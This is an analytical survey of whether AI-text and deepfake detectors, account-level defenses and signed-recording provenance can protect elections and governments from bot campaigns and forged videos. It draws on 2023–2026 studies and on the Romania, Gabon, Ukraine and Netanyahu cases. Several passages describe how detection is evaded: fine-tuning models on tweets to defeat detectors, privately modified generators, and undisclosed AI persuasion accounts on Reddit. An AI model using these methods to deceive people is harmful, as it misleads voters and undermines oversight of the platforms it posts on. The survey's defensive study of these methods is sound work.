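Sadasivan and colleagues expected the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text to shrink as models improve, making detection steadily harder. Their evidence came partly from GPT-2, a 2019 family of models in which the larger ones wrote text statistically closer to the human sample. GPT-2 learned only to continue web text, whereas later models also go through post-training, which seems to give them recognizable habits. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily write more like a person unless someone makes it do so.

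*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the theorem but points out that a platform rarely has to judge an account by a single post. Suppose the only difference is that 60% of a machine's posts have some feature of style, compared with 40% of a person's. TV is then 0.2, and the best guess from one post is right 60% of the time. If the platform looks at 25 posts and goes with the majority, it is right 85% of the time, and with 101 posts, 98%. The paper shows that the number of posts needed grows roughly with 1/TV², so halving the difference between machine and human text quadruples the number of posts needed.

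This calculation assumes that the posts come from one source and are independent of each other. But the officers could post once from each of a thousand accounts. The platform would then have to find out that the same people run the accounts before it could pool their posts, and the text alone may not reveal that.

### Detectors in 2026

Text from an older model should be easier to recognize, and Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a modest effect of this kind in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*. They had 15 models released between 2023 and 2026 write 1,000 texts each, mostly of 150 to 300 words, and then had every model judge all the texts. The judges' average accuracy was 80% on texts by Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from 2024, and 73% on texts by Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from 2026.

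The age of the judge mattered much more. The oldest judge models were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and the newest were right 94% of the time. Having the better model gives defenders an advantage, at least when the writer isn't trying to avoid detection.

The best detectors now very rarely mistake long human-written texts for machine-written ones. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram 4.1 also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts (one of the researchers works for Pangram's maker). On a smaller sample, the most accurate open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was right 83% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

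These documents averaged about 750 words, but social media posts are much shorter, which makes machine-written ones harder to detect. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. The imitations averaged 136 characters. Three detectors that needed no special training reached AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.68, while the best detector trained on such imitations reached 0.97.

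By the theorem, an AUROC of 0.97 is possible only if TV is at least 0.75. The posts were therefore distinguishable from human ones, and the ready-made detectors failed because they relied on the wrong signs. But on messages from real AI-driven Twitter bots, the specially trained detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.72. They had been trained on imitations made in the laboratory, and a platform doesn't get labeled examples from an attacker.

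An attacker can also change how the model writes. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, gave several models a little further training on ordinary tweets, for no more than $26 each. This training reduced the commercial detector GPTZero's accuracy on tweets by the open-weight Llama 3 8B from 91% to 50%, the same as guessing. Human readers were right 54% of the time about tweets from a similarly trained GPT-4o.

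In this experiment, an older or smaller model was at a disadvantage mainly when the detector had been trained on the attacker's own output. Such a detector was 80% accurate on text from the small Llama model and 72% accurate on text from GPT-4o. With ready-made detectors, which did poorly on both, the difference nearly vanished. The second result is closer to the officers' situation, because they would keep their trained model private. Detectors have improved since 2025, but there seems to be no public test of the newest ones on short posts of this kind.

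Two other results should worry a government outside the English-speaking world or one facing an attacker who disguises text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 older web pages used as human controls, but caught only 71% of machine-written texts in languages other than English. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that detectors caught fewer than 4% of machine-rewritten research abstracts after software had disguised them. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts that AI had only lightly edited, so honest users were more likely to be flagged than people who disguised their use of AI.

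Knowing which model wrote a post would help investigators, but they could also identify the wrong model. In tests by Desai and colleagues, the three strongest judges attributed at least 89% of texts by GLM-5.3 to Claude, perhaps because GLM-5.3's makers had trained it on Claude's output. An investigator who relied on style alone might ask Anthropic for records that don't exist.

### A million posts

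A detector that sounds accurate can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, and machines wrote 10,000 of them. The detector catches 95% of the machine posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, so it flags 9,500 machine posts and 9,900 human posts. If the platform deletes every flagged post, 51% of the posts it deletes will be by people.

In general, if π is the share of posts that machines wrote, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts it wrongly flags, the share of flagged posts that are machine-written is

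πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

When machine posts are rare, the false positive rate (f) matters far more than the share of machine posts the detector catches (t). At the rates Gemini 4 Carbon achieved on long documents, the detector would flag 9,700 machine posts and about 99 human ones, so 99% of its flags would be correct.

A low f may not last, however. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors, each set to wrongly flag 1% of human text, on altered human text. Paraphrasing raised the rate to 14% for Binoculars, a widely used research detector. If rewriting tools became popular and had the same effect on all human posts in the example, the platform would wrongly flag 138,600 of them, and only 6% of its flags would be correct.

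Machine-written text doesn't necessarily come from a fake account. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote 31% of the text on better-quality web pages in August 2026. Much of that presumably came from people who use AI to say what they mean. A soldier who has a chatbot correct the spelling in a post is a genuine participant in the debate, while someone paid to post under twenty false names isn't, even if they type every word. To protect an election, a platform therefore needs to know who controls the accounts.

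### Romania's annulled election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote. Polls had given him little chance, and he had declared no campaign spending, but his videos had spread widely on TikTok. On December 6, after second-round voting had begun abroad, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election.

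Two days earlier, the president had declassified intelligence documents about the campaign. They alleged that about 25,000 TikTok accounts supporting Georgescu had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, including nearly 800 that were created in 2016 and had been almost inactive until then. They also alleged that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu, and they compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere. The court cited undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI. But the published documents mainly described coordinated accounts and paid influencers, and showed little about what AI had done.

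There is good evidence that some of the support was fake. TikTok later reported removing a network of more than 27,000 accounts that was run through a seller of fake engagement and had promoted Georgescu and a far-right party. The published evidence didn't establish that Russia directed the campaign or that fake accounts changed the result. Georgescu denied wrongdoing and called the annulment a coup.

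The source of the money is also disputed. Snoop, a Romanian investigative outlet, reported that the National Liberal Party, then part of the government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party denied intending to help him. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned that courts shouldn't annul an election based on classified intelligence alone. The authorities then barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025.

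A text detector would have helped very little in this case. The useful evidence was about when accounts became active and who paid for them, and TikTok held much of it. It also came too late, after people had voted. If a platform had shared such evidence during the two weeks of growing activity, Romania would have had better choices than accepting a suspicious result or canceling an election.

The annulment also suggests how a president who has lost an election could usurp power, by claiming that bots decided the election and asking a friendly court to annul the result. Fake accounts appear in almost every campaign, so the president could usually find some. A court therefore needs public evidence of how large the operation was and whom it reached, and someone independent to assess that evidence.

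### Bots that nobody noticed

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. They didn't tell the users or the moderators. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some claimed to be a rape survivor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers' models included Llama 3.1 405B, the open-weight model that nearly matched GPT-4o in the British persuasion experiments.

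According to the researchers' draft, no user said they suspected that AI had written the comments. More than a hundred times, a user credited one of the comments with changing their view. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The university reprimanded the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts on its own. So the company, which can see how an account connects and behaves, had noticed something that readers of the text had not. Some accounts still lasted for months in a forum with active moderators, even though the small academic team running them was studying persuasion and had no special reason to perfect its disguise.

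### Influence operations and swarms

AI developers can see some influence operations because the operators use their models. In June 2025, OpenAI described a network, probably from China, that wrote dozens of critical comments about a Taiwanese video game and then an article claiming that the game had met with widespread criticism. Also in 2025, Anthropic found a commercial service running more than 100 false personas for several clients. The service used Claude to write their comments and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. None of its content went viral.

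Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Influence operations are one of its seven categories, and those responsible for the cases include state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Apart from one case of illicit copying, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so the influence operators used weaker ones. They may not have needed better models, or the safeguards on the strongest models may have kept them away.

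Such reports don't show how common these operations are. They cover only people who used a monitored service and were caught, so they miss anyone running an open-weight model.

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns of a further step, in which many AI agents coordinate among themselves, join communities and create the impression that everyone there agrees. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder and Badji, 2026) distinguishes a swarm, whose agents persist over time and adapt, from a centrally managed set of false personas. Anthropic's 2025 case resembles the centrally managed kind.

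Schroeder and Badji say there is no clear evidence yet of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect conflict-affected countries to be vulnerable as the components become cheaper, and note that models and defenses both have less training data in many African languages. The warning is plausible, but a swarm would still need an audience. It would have the best chance in a small community, where forty accounts can look like a majority. The 200 soldiers in the group chat, however, know each other and would notice forty strangers.

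### Defenses that don't judge the text

Better writing doesn't hide when an account was created or how it has behaved since. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested this on 2,432 labeled Twitter accounts. A detector using only the accounts' history did about as well as one that also used the text, and it did equally well after the researchers rewrote the bots' tweets to resemble human ones. This defense doesn't depend on who has the better language model. But an attacker can prepare accounts years ahead or buy old ones, as the accounts from 2016 in the Romanian documents suggest.

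Network analysis looks for accounts that follow each other in unusually dense groups or become active at the same moments. It can link the officers' thousand accounts even if each one posts only once. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that published tests often make bot detection look better than it is because they compare bots with randomly chosen users, and it recommends comparing them with real people who post just as often. Members of a protest movement also know each other and post at the same time, so a careless network analysis could silence the citizens who are resisting the officers.

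A platform can also make accounts more expensive by asking for a phone number, a payment or an identity document. If an account costs c dollars and publishes k posts before the platform removes it, each post costs the attacker

c / k

plus the small cost of writing it. Suppose an account costs $2. If it survives for 1,000 posts, each costs a fifth of a cent, and if it survives for 10, each costs 20 cents. At the higher price, a million posts cost $200,000. Verification is thus most useful to a platform that also removes fake accounts quickly.

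Strict verification is dangerous for people who need anonymity. An officer who knows about a planned coup may be willing to warn the public only under a false name. If the platform keeps a list of real names and the coup succeeds, the new rulers can demand the list. The platform could reduce this danger by having an independent body confirm that each account belongs to a different person without revealing who, but the public would then have to trust that body.

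Even without such a list, AI is also making it harder to stay anonymous. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments from the text alone, and 69% of those by the most active users. It also identified who wrote 55% of a set of anonymous peer reviews that had never been public. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so for only 5% of the reviews. For now, a usurper who wants to unmask critics this way is much worse off with a lagging model, but a president who already controls the government may have access to the best ones.

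A platform can limit reach without determining who is genuine. It can restrict how many people see a new account's posts, or slow the forwarding of any message that spreads unusually fast. The officers would then need more accounts or more time, which they may not have on the night of a coup. The limits also reduce everyone else's reach, including that of a soldier who opened an account an hour earlier to report that tanks were leaving the barracks.

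## Telling forged video and audio from real recordings

The officers could also forge a video of the elected president resigning, or a recording of a general ordering troops to stay in their barracks. The government can deny that the recording is real, but people may want proof, which the government would have to provide within hours. Forensic detectors, programs that look for signs of forgery in the recording itself, often score almost perfectly in the laboratory but do much worse on forgeries that people have circulated.

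### Forgeries collected in 2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects video, audio and images that people flagged as possible fakes during 2024. Journalists, and later the general public, submitted material to TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit detection website. The researchers added posts from X that users' notes had marked as possibly manipulated. The collection contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. People often submitted things they couldn't judge themselves, so these items are probably harder to classify than a random sample of fakes.

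A team of seven labeled the material by tracing original sources and looking for signs of manipulation, and discarded anything it couldn't classify as real or fake. When the team's leader rechecked a tenth of the material, one label was "real" and the other "fake" in at most 2.1% of cases.

The researchers then ran three open-source detectors for each medium. These are the average AUROCs:

| Medium | Older benchmarks | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Drop |
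|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% |

The paper's abstract gives the drop for video as 50%, but its detailed scores work out to 41%. Even with this smaller drop, the video detectors kept only about a tenth of their advantage over guessing, which scores 0.5.

Commercial detectors did better, with the best scoring 0.79 for video, 0.90 for images and 0.93 for audio. The audio score is inflated because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some of the audio. None was right 90% of the time, which the researchers consider a minimum for human analysts. Retraining on 60% of the collection raised the best open-source video detector's score on the rest from 0.63 to 0.82. Training on recent forgeries seems to matter at least as much as the detector's design.

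### What detectors look for

A face swap pastes a generated face into a real frame, which leaves a seam where the two parts differ slightly in color, sharpness or noise. Many newer generators produce the whole frame, so there is no seam. They first compute a compressed version of the picture, then turn it into pixels with a component called a decoder, which leaves faint patterns in everything it produces. An analyst or a program can also check whether the light on a face fits the room, whether the lips match the sound, and whether the face moves naturally. Cloned voices can have small irregularities in their sound spectrum.

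Most detectors learn such signs from examples, and they miss the signs that their examples lacked. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *TwinD*, show this by training the same detector on different fakes:

| Fakes used in training | AUROC on pasted faces | AUROC on fully generated frames |
|---|---|---|
| Older face manipulations | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Real frames passed through a decoder | 0.65 | 0.91 |
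| Both, plus artificially blended frames | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A detector can also learn to rely on features that have nothing to do with forgery. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* that the detector Skyra was much more likely to call a clip fake if it ended at exactly 5.00 seconds, probably because many fakes in its training data did. When the researchers replaced the time stamps with plain frame numbers, the accuracy of one version fell from 68.5% to 54.4%, although the pictures were the same. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to such shortcuts.

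Voice detectors have the same weakness. In *Warning*, a 2023 study of cloned speech, they were perfect on the kind of speech they had trained on, but their AUROC on other speech was 0.25, meaning they usually rated real voices as more suspicious than fake ones. *VoxENES 2026* (2026) tested eight detectors on newer speech generators and found that the problem persists, with a large performance gap.

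### Where detection stands in late 2026

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) mixed 271 real five-second videos of people speaking in public with 2,420 made by seven recent generators. The best of nine existing detectors reached an AUROC of 0.70, and several performed close to chance. Two months later, in November, TwinD reached 0.96 on the same videos without training on output from any of those generators. Across 19 collections of real and forged faces, it averaged 0.96 and never fell below 0.90. One training run takes about an hour on a single graphics processor, so even a small government could afford to keep such a detector up to date.

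This is a big improvement, but it may not carry over to forgeries in circulation. Two of TwinD's developers also helped build DF26, and Deepfake-Eval-2024 isn't among the 19 collections. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) reports a test of the company BitMind's own detector on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The detector's AUROC for video was 0.82, slightly above that of the best commercial detector of 2024. But when it was set to wrongly flag only 1% of real videos, it caught only 24% of the fakes. At that setting, if 1% of the videos a broadcaster checks are forged, only about 20% of the flagged videos would be fake.

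General-purpose AI models can also act as detectors. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested several on 173 real and fake political videos from social media. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.85, while the best commercial detector scored 0.78 and most free models scored near or below 0.5. In this test, the side with the better model had a clear advantage. But the paid models can search the web, so they may have found fact-checkers' articles about some of the videos, and no such articles would exist yet for a video posted on the night of a coup.

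TwinD examines only faces, but the officers might prefer to forge footage of a burning polling station. Liang and colleagues took the opening frame of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and had nine generators continue the scene. Seven conventional detectors had an average score of 0.57 or lower on every generator. The best general-purpose model they tested, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, was correct about 63% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 labeled almost every clip real. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

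Sharing a video makes detection harder still. Platforms compress and resize uploads, and someone may record a video off a screen and post it again, which can erase the faint traces that detectors rely on. When Liang and colleagues simulated this, the share of fakes caught by detectors of Skyra's type fell from 46% to 1.4%. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with images. One detector was right 90% of the time overall but only 64% of the time on re-recorded copies. Lin and colleagues found that further processing made little difference to detecting political fakes, presumably because a platform had already processed them.

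A broadcaster should therefore ask for the earliest copy it can get. But the earliest copy of a forgery may be on the officers' own computer, and the broadcaster will often have only a forwarded copy.

### Whether an older generator is enough

The officers would probably use an open-weight video generator, since they could run it themselves and commercial ones block some requests. The officers would want to forge an official statement. Shykula and colleagues made no videos of this kind with commercial generators, because the platform they used restricted them.

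Forgers who use open-weight generators might not lose much realism. LTX 2.3, an open-weight generator from March 2026, fooled people more often than any other generator in DF26. When it started from a real frame, viewers called 25% of its videos fake, but they also called 24% of the real videos fake, so they essentially could not tell the two apart. Making a video took about three minutes on one high-end processor. Liang and colleagues found a larger difference between open-weight and closed generators. Their reviewers recognized 53% of the videos from closed generators as fake and 69% of those from open-weight ones, so the open-weight videos still deceived them almost a third of the time.

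Detectors can catch forged videos that fool people. On the LTX videos that fooled viewers most, three older detectors scored between 0.80 and 0.84, and TwinD, the newest, scored 0.98. TwinD's performance also depends less on the generator's age and origin. Two older detectors scored 0.57 and 0.71 on open-weight generators but only 0.35 and 0.48 on closed ones. TwinD averaged 0.96 on open-weight generators and 0.95 on closed ones.

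Defenders can also prepare for a widely known generator by downloading it and making as many examples as they like. In *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026), a detector caught 96.2% of fake face images after training on 10 examples from each of eight recent generators, and 99.6% after 100. All the images in that test were fake, so the result doesn't show how many real faces the retrained detector would flag as fake.

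Training a detector on videos from one generator doesn't always help it detect videos from another. When Shykula and colleagues retrained a detector on videos from the open-weight HunyuanVideo 1.5, its score on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, but its score on Kling 3.0 stayed at about 0.70. Training on LTX videos instead lowered its average score across all generators from 0.76 to 0.72.

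The officers could also modify a generator privately, which would leave defenders with no examples to study. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that the usual method of modifying image generators is easy to misuse because it needs only a handful of pictures and fairly little computing. Dawkins and colleagues found that a little private training was enough to hide machine-written tweets from a commercial detector, and something similar might work for video.

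TwinD's results give some reason for optimism about detecting the output of privately modified generators. It learned from the decoder of a single public generator and still recognized the output of 17 generators it had never seen, with an average score of 0.96. Cheap modifications usually change what a generator depicts more than how it produces pixels, so many of the traces may remain. But that is a guess until somebody tests the newest detectors on privately modified generators. A forger who releases a single video on the decisive night also leaves defenders little time to check whether their detectors work on it.

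### How well people do unaided

In DF26, an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched short clips without sound. They recognized 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real videos. On two slightly older collections, they had recognized 70% and 75% of the fakes.

Shykula and colleagues describe the 52.6% detection rate for fakes as near chance, which is a little too harsh. The viewers called only 24% of the real videos fake, so people who guessed at random but called videos fake at that same rate would have caught about 24% of the fakes. Averaged over real and fake videos, the viewers were right 64% of the time, which is still far too unreliable for deciding whether a president has resigned.

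Studies differ widely on how well people can spot forgeries. Shykula and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 56 papers that found human accuracy to be near chance. *Is this real?*, a study from January 2026, summarizes earlier experiments in which people judged videos correctly 58% to 89% of the time. They did no better than chance on still faces in some experiments and were right 60% to 65% of the time in others, and they were overconfident.

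People who heard cloned speech in the 2023 study misjudged about a quarter of the clips, and hearing examples beforehand barely helped. Averaging many listeners' judgments raised the AUROC from 0.74 to 0.96. A newsroom could therefore ask twenty colleagues to listen separately instead of relying on one, but this works only if they make different mistakes. Liang and colleagues collected 633 generated videos that all five of their reviewers had called real, and more reviewers would probably not have helped much with those.

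In a real crisis, people can examine a recording and also ask who posted it first, whether other witnesses filmed the same event, and whether the president is available to answer questions. Chandra and colleagues' labelers also relied heavily on tracing sources, and better video generators do not make this less useful.

### Signed recordings

Provenance is a verifiable record of a recording's origin and edits. A government can use it to show that a recording is genuine, instead of having to prove that others are forged. The main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a nonprofit standards body. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists questions that a record should help answer, such as who created a file, whether they used AI, and whether anyone edited it later.

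The record depends on a digital signature. When someone takes a picture, the camera first computes a hash, a short number that depends on every part of the file. It then combines the hash with a secret key to produce the signature:

s = Sign(k, H(x))

Here x is the recording, H(x) is its hash and k is the secret key. Anyone can check the signature s with the matching public key, which doesn't reveal k. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so the check fails. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry describing what it changed.

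The officers would need the secret key to fake the signature, and a better video generator doesn't help them get it. Defenders don't need a better detector either, because the cryptographic check gives the same result whichever side has the newer model. A detector, by contrast, can become less reliable with each new generator until defenders retrain it.

The check is reliable only if the key is secure. Officers who seize the presidential press office may also seize its cameras, so the government needs a quick way to cancel a key and notify broadcasters.

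A valid record shows which device or program signed the file and which changes it declared, but as Jia and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the depicted event happened. A camera will sign a recording of a staged scene or a picture of another picture, and anyone can add a false caption to a genuine video.

A missing record does little to prove that a recording is forged, because most cameras and phones in use don't create one. Platforms can also strip the record during upload, according to SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, though this is a software company's blog post and not a strong source. Lin and colleagues warn of the opposite mistake, where people who see labels on some AI-made content assume that anything without a label is trustworthy.

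Support for the C2PA standard has grown, but unevenly. Leica and Nikon began adding it to cameras in 2022, and Sony and Fujifilm followed in 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025). Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones attached a record only to photos edited with AI. Google's Pixel 10, by contrast, signs every photo taken with its camera app, according to Lynch and Hanna's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (2025).

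The standard came to video later than to photos. In July 2025, Sony announced the first camcorder that supports it for video, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *5,000 members*. Sony also lets news organizations publish a link to a video's record, which should help when a platform strips the record from the file. The standard has since expanded to live streams.

C2PA (2026) says that more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications of Content Credentials, and TikTok joined its steering committee in July. Both show that companies are interested, but a broadcaster would want to know what share of videos reach viewers with an intact record, which C2PA's count doesn't measure.

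A government can start signing its videos before everyone's phone supports signing, because it chooses its own cameras. If the president's office signs every official video, and broadcasters know this and check for the signature, they have good reason to hold back an unsigned video of the president resigning until they have spoken to the president. The office has to start well before a crisis, because a missing signature is suspicious only if people have learned to expect one.

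Citizens are in a weaker position. A soldier who films tanks leaving the barracks probably has a phone that doesn't sign videos. The soldier may also fear being identified by a signature, although Google says it designed Pixel's certificates to protect privacy. If the public learns to distrust all unsigned videos, the officers can dismiss the soldier's genuine video as a fake.

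## Forged and disputed videos in Gabon and Ukraine

A genuine video that people suspect is fake can also help someone trying to seize power. Such a video preceded a coup attempt in Gabon in January 2019. In Ukraine in March 2022, a forged video appeared to show the president surrendering, but it failed within a day.

### The New Year's address

President Ali Bongo had been abroad for medical treatment since October 2018, and his government said very little about why. On December 9 the vice president announced that Bongo had had a stroke. The public saw only a few pictures and a silent video of him before his New Year's address, according to Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019).

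The address only increased the suspicion. Bongo's face hardly moved, his speech sounded unusual, and he blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the normal rate. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against him twice, called the video a deepfake. The suspicion had some basis, because the government had a motive to hide a serious illness. The constitution required a new election within 60 days if Bongo was unfit to govern, and his family had dominated Gabon's presidential elections since 1967.

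Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told Mother Jones that something looked wrong with the video. The detection company Deeptrace Labs thought it was genuine, but neither could be certain. The activist Marc Ona Essangui believed the government was concealing Bongo's condition, but he also believed the man in the video was Bongo, changed by the stroke. MIT Technology Review reports that later forensic analysis found no manipulation. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributes his appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

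On January 7, a week after the address, soldiers seized the state radio station. Their leader, Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang, said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, according to TimesLIVE's *Gabon soldiers seize state radio in apparent coup attempt* (2019). The plotters also called it a "pitiful sight", as City A.M.'s *Soldiers seize radio station in oil-rich Gabon in coup attempt* reports. These complaints about a sick president make sense only if the man on the screen really was Bongo. Hours later the presidency announced that Obiang had been arrested and that two of his soldiers were dead, according to DW.

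The evidence suggests that talk of a deepfake added to a distrust that months of official silence had created. The plotters used that distrust but, as far as the reports show, did not call the video fake. People often go further than this evidence and say that a suspected deepfake helped to cause the coup attempt. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), for example, says the allegation helped to spur it. An honest account of Bongo's health might have helped the government more than any forensic report.

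### The surrender video

On March 16, 2022, about three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, a forged one-minute video appeared in which President Volodymyr Zelensky told Ukrainian troops to lay down their weapons. Hackers had put it on the website of the newspaper Segodnya. They had also broken into the television channel Ukraine 24. The Independent's *Facebook removes ‘deepfake’ video of Ukrainian president* reports that the video aired there, but the channel's statement, in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022), mentions only the running text at the bottom of the screen. Either way, the break-ins gave the forgers an audience, which AI persuasion campaigns usually lack.

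The forgery was poor. Fortune (2022) describes Zelensky's head "planted crudely on a pale, motionless body". Ukrainians had also been warned two weeks earlier. On March 2, the government's Center for Strategic Communications told them that they might see Zelensky announce a surrender on television and that it would be fake, according to Mimikama, an Austrian fact-checking site.

Zelensky answered the same day in a video that the defense ministry posted, as IBTimes' *Deepfake Video Shows Zelensky Asking Ukrainians To Surrender To Russia [Watch]* shows. He said he was at home defending Ukraine, and that if anyone should lay down their arms, it was the Russian soldiers, according to Futurism. Facebook's owner, Meta, removed the forgery from its platforms. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, told Fortune that the forgery failed because it wasn't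 convincing and Zelensky could reply quickly. He warned against assuming that later forgeries would be as unconvincing.

### Which of these defenses would work today

Ukraine could no longer count on forged videos being poorly made, because viewers in the DF26 tests could barely tell the best open-weight generator's videos from real ones.

Advance warning should still help, and it requires almost no resources. It doesn't depend on who has the better model, because people who expect a fake surrender have a reason to doubt the video however good it looks. But they may then doubt a genuine address too.

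A quick reply from the leader still helps, but it persuades fewer people than it once did. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, did not appear in public for several days, and pro-Iran accounts claimed that a missile had killed or injured him. He then gave a press conference by video link for security reasons, according to TPS's *Netanyahu Takes a Coffee Break to Swipe at Online Death Claims*. He seemed to have six fingers in a blurry still from the video, and Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, told users that the footage was AI-generated (Chowdhury, 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*).

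Netanyahu then posted a video from a coffee shop, in which he held up both hands, followed by two more videos. People called these fake too. Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no sign of manipulation in the coffee shop video, but two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, according to PolitiFact. IBTimes UK's *Benjamin Netanyahu Is Dead Rumours Explained* reports that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17, though that count presumably includes jokes and denials.

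Three videos didn't convince everyone on the internet that Netanyahu was alive, but he didn't need to convince everyone. A leader in a crisis mainly has to convince the ministers and generals who carry out orders, and they can phone the leader or meet in person. None of these reports suggests that Israel's own officials doubted he was alive.

All this assumes the leader is free to answer. In August 2023, a second coup attempt in Gabon succeeded. The soldiers confined Bongo to his residence, but a video got out in which he asked "friends all over the world" to "make noise". A communications company that had worked for the presidency confirmed to the BBC that the video was genuine, according to MyJoyOnline. The appeal appeared on the day of the coup and didn't stop it. USIP's *What to Know About Gabon’s Coup* describes a calm capital where the junta was consolidating its control and some citizens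 supported the junta.

The dismissed officers could detain the president and then release a forged resignation, when nobody could ask the president about it. They might not need the forgery, since they could force the president to read a resignation aloud. A perfect detector would classify that recording as real, and a provenance signature from the president's camera would be valid.

They could also cut communications. According to the Ukrainian warning of March 2, Russia would only have to fake a victory and shut down the internet and other contact with the outside world. A government can prepare by deciding in advance who speaks if the president can't, and by keeping at least one of those people somewhere else with a separate way to broadcast.

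### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2019), in *Deep Fakes*, described a harm that requires no forgery. As people learn how convincing fakes can be, it becomes easier for someone to dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Chesney and Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend, and point out that it grows as public education about deepfakes succeeds. Warnings like Ukraine's therefore also make it easier to dismiss genuine recordings.

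Schiff and colleagues measured the liar's dividend in five survey experiments in 2021 and 2022, with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned about a real, embarrassing remark by one of four politicians who were no longer active, two from each party. Most read about the remark, but in two experiments some watched it on video. Some participants then saw an invented reply in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

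After a written story, the two versions raised support for the politician by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the other party became somewhat more supportive.

The politicians' replies to videos mostly failed. Only one of four tests found a gain from blaming opponents, of 0.14 standard deviations. That test took place in November 2022, just after an election, when 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. The comparison between text and video isn't perfectly fair, because claiming that somebody had made a deepfake of them was a bolder statement for the politicians than denying a written story.

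Claims of fakery also worked better than apologies, but not significantly better than plain denials. So AI may have added little to what liars could already achieve, unless distrust of the media has made plain denials more effective too.

These results suggest that the officers would find the soldier's video of tanks leaving the barracks somewhat harder to dismiss than a written report. But the experiments ended before convincing video generators were widely available, and I expect video has lost part of its advantage since then. The participants were also Americans judging an old scandal, who had much less at stake than Gabonese or Ukrainians during a coup or a war.

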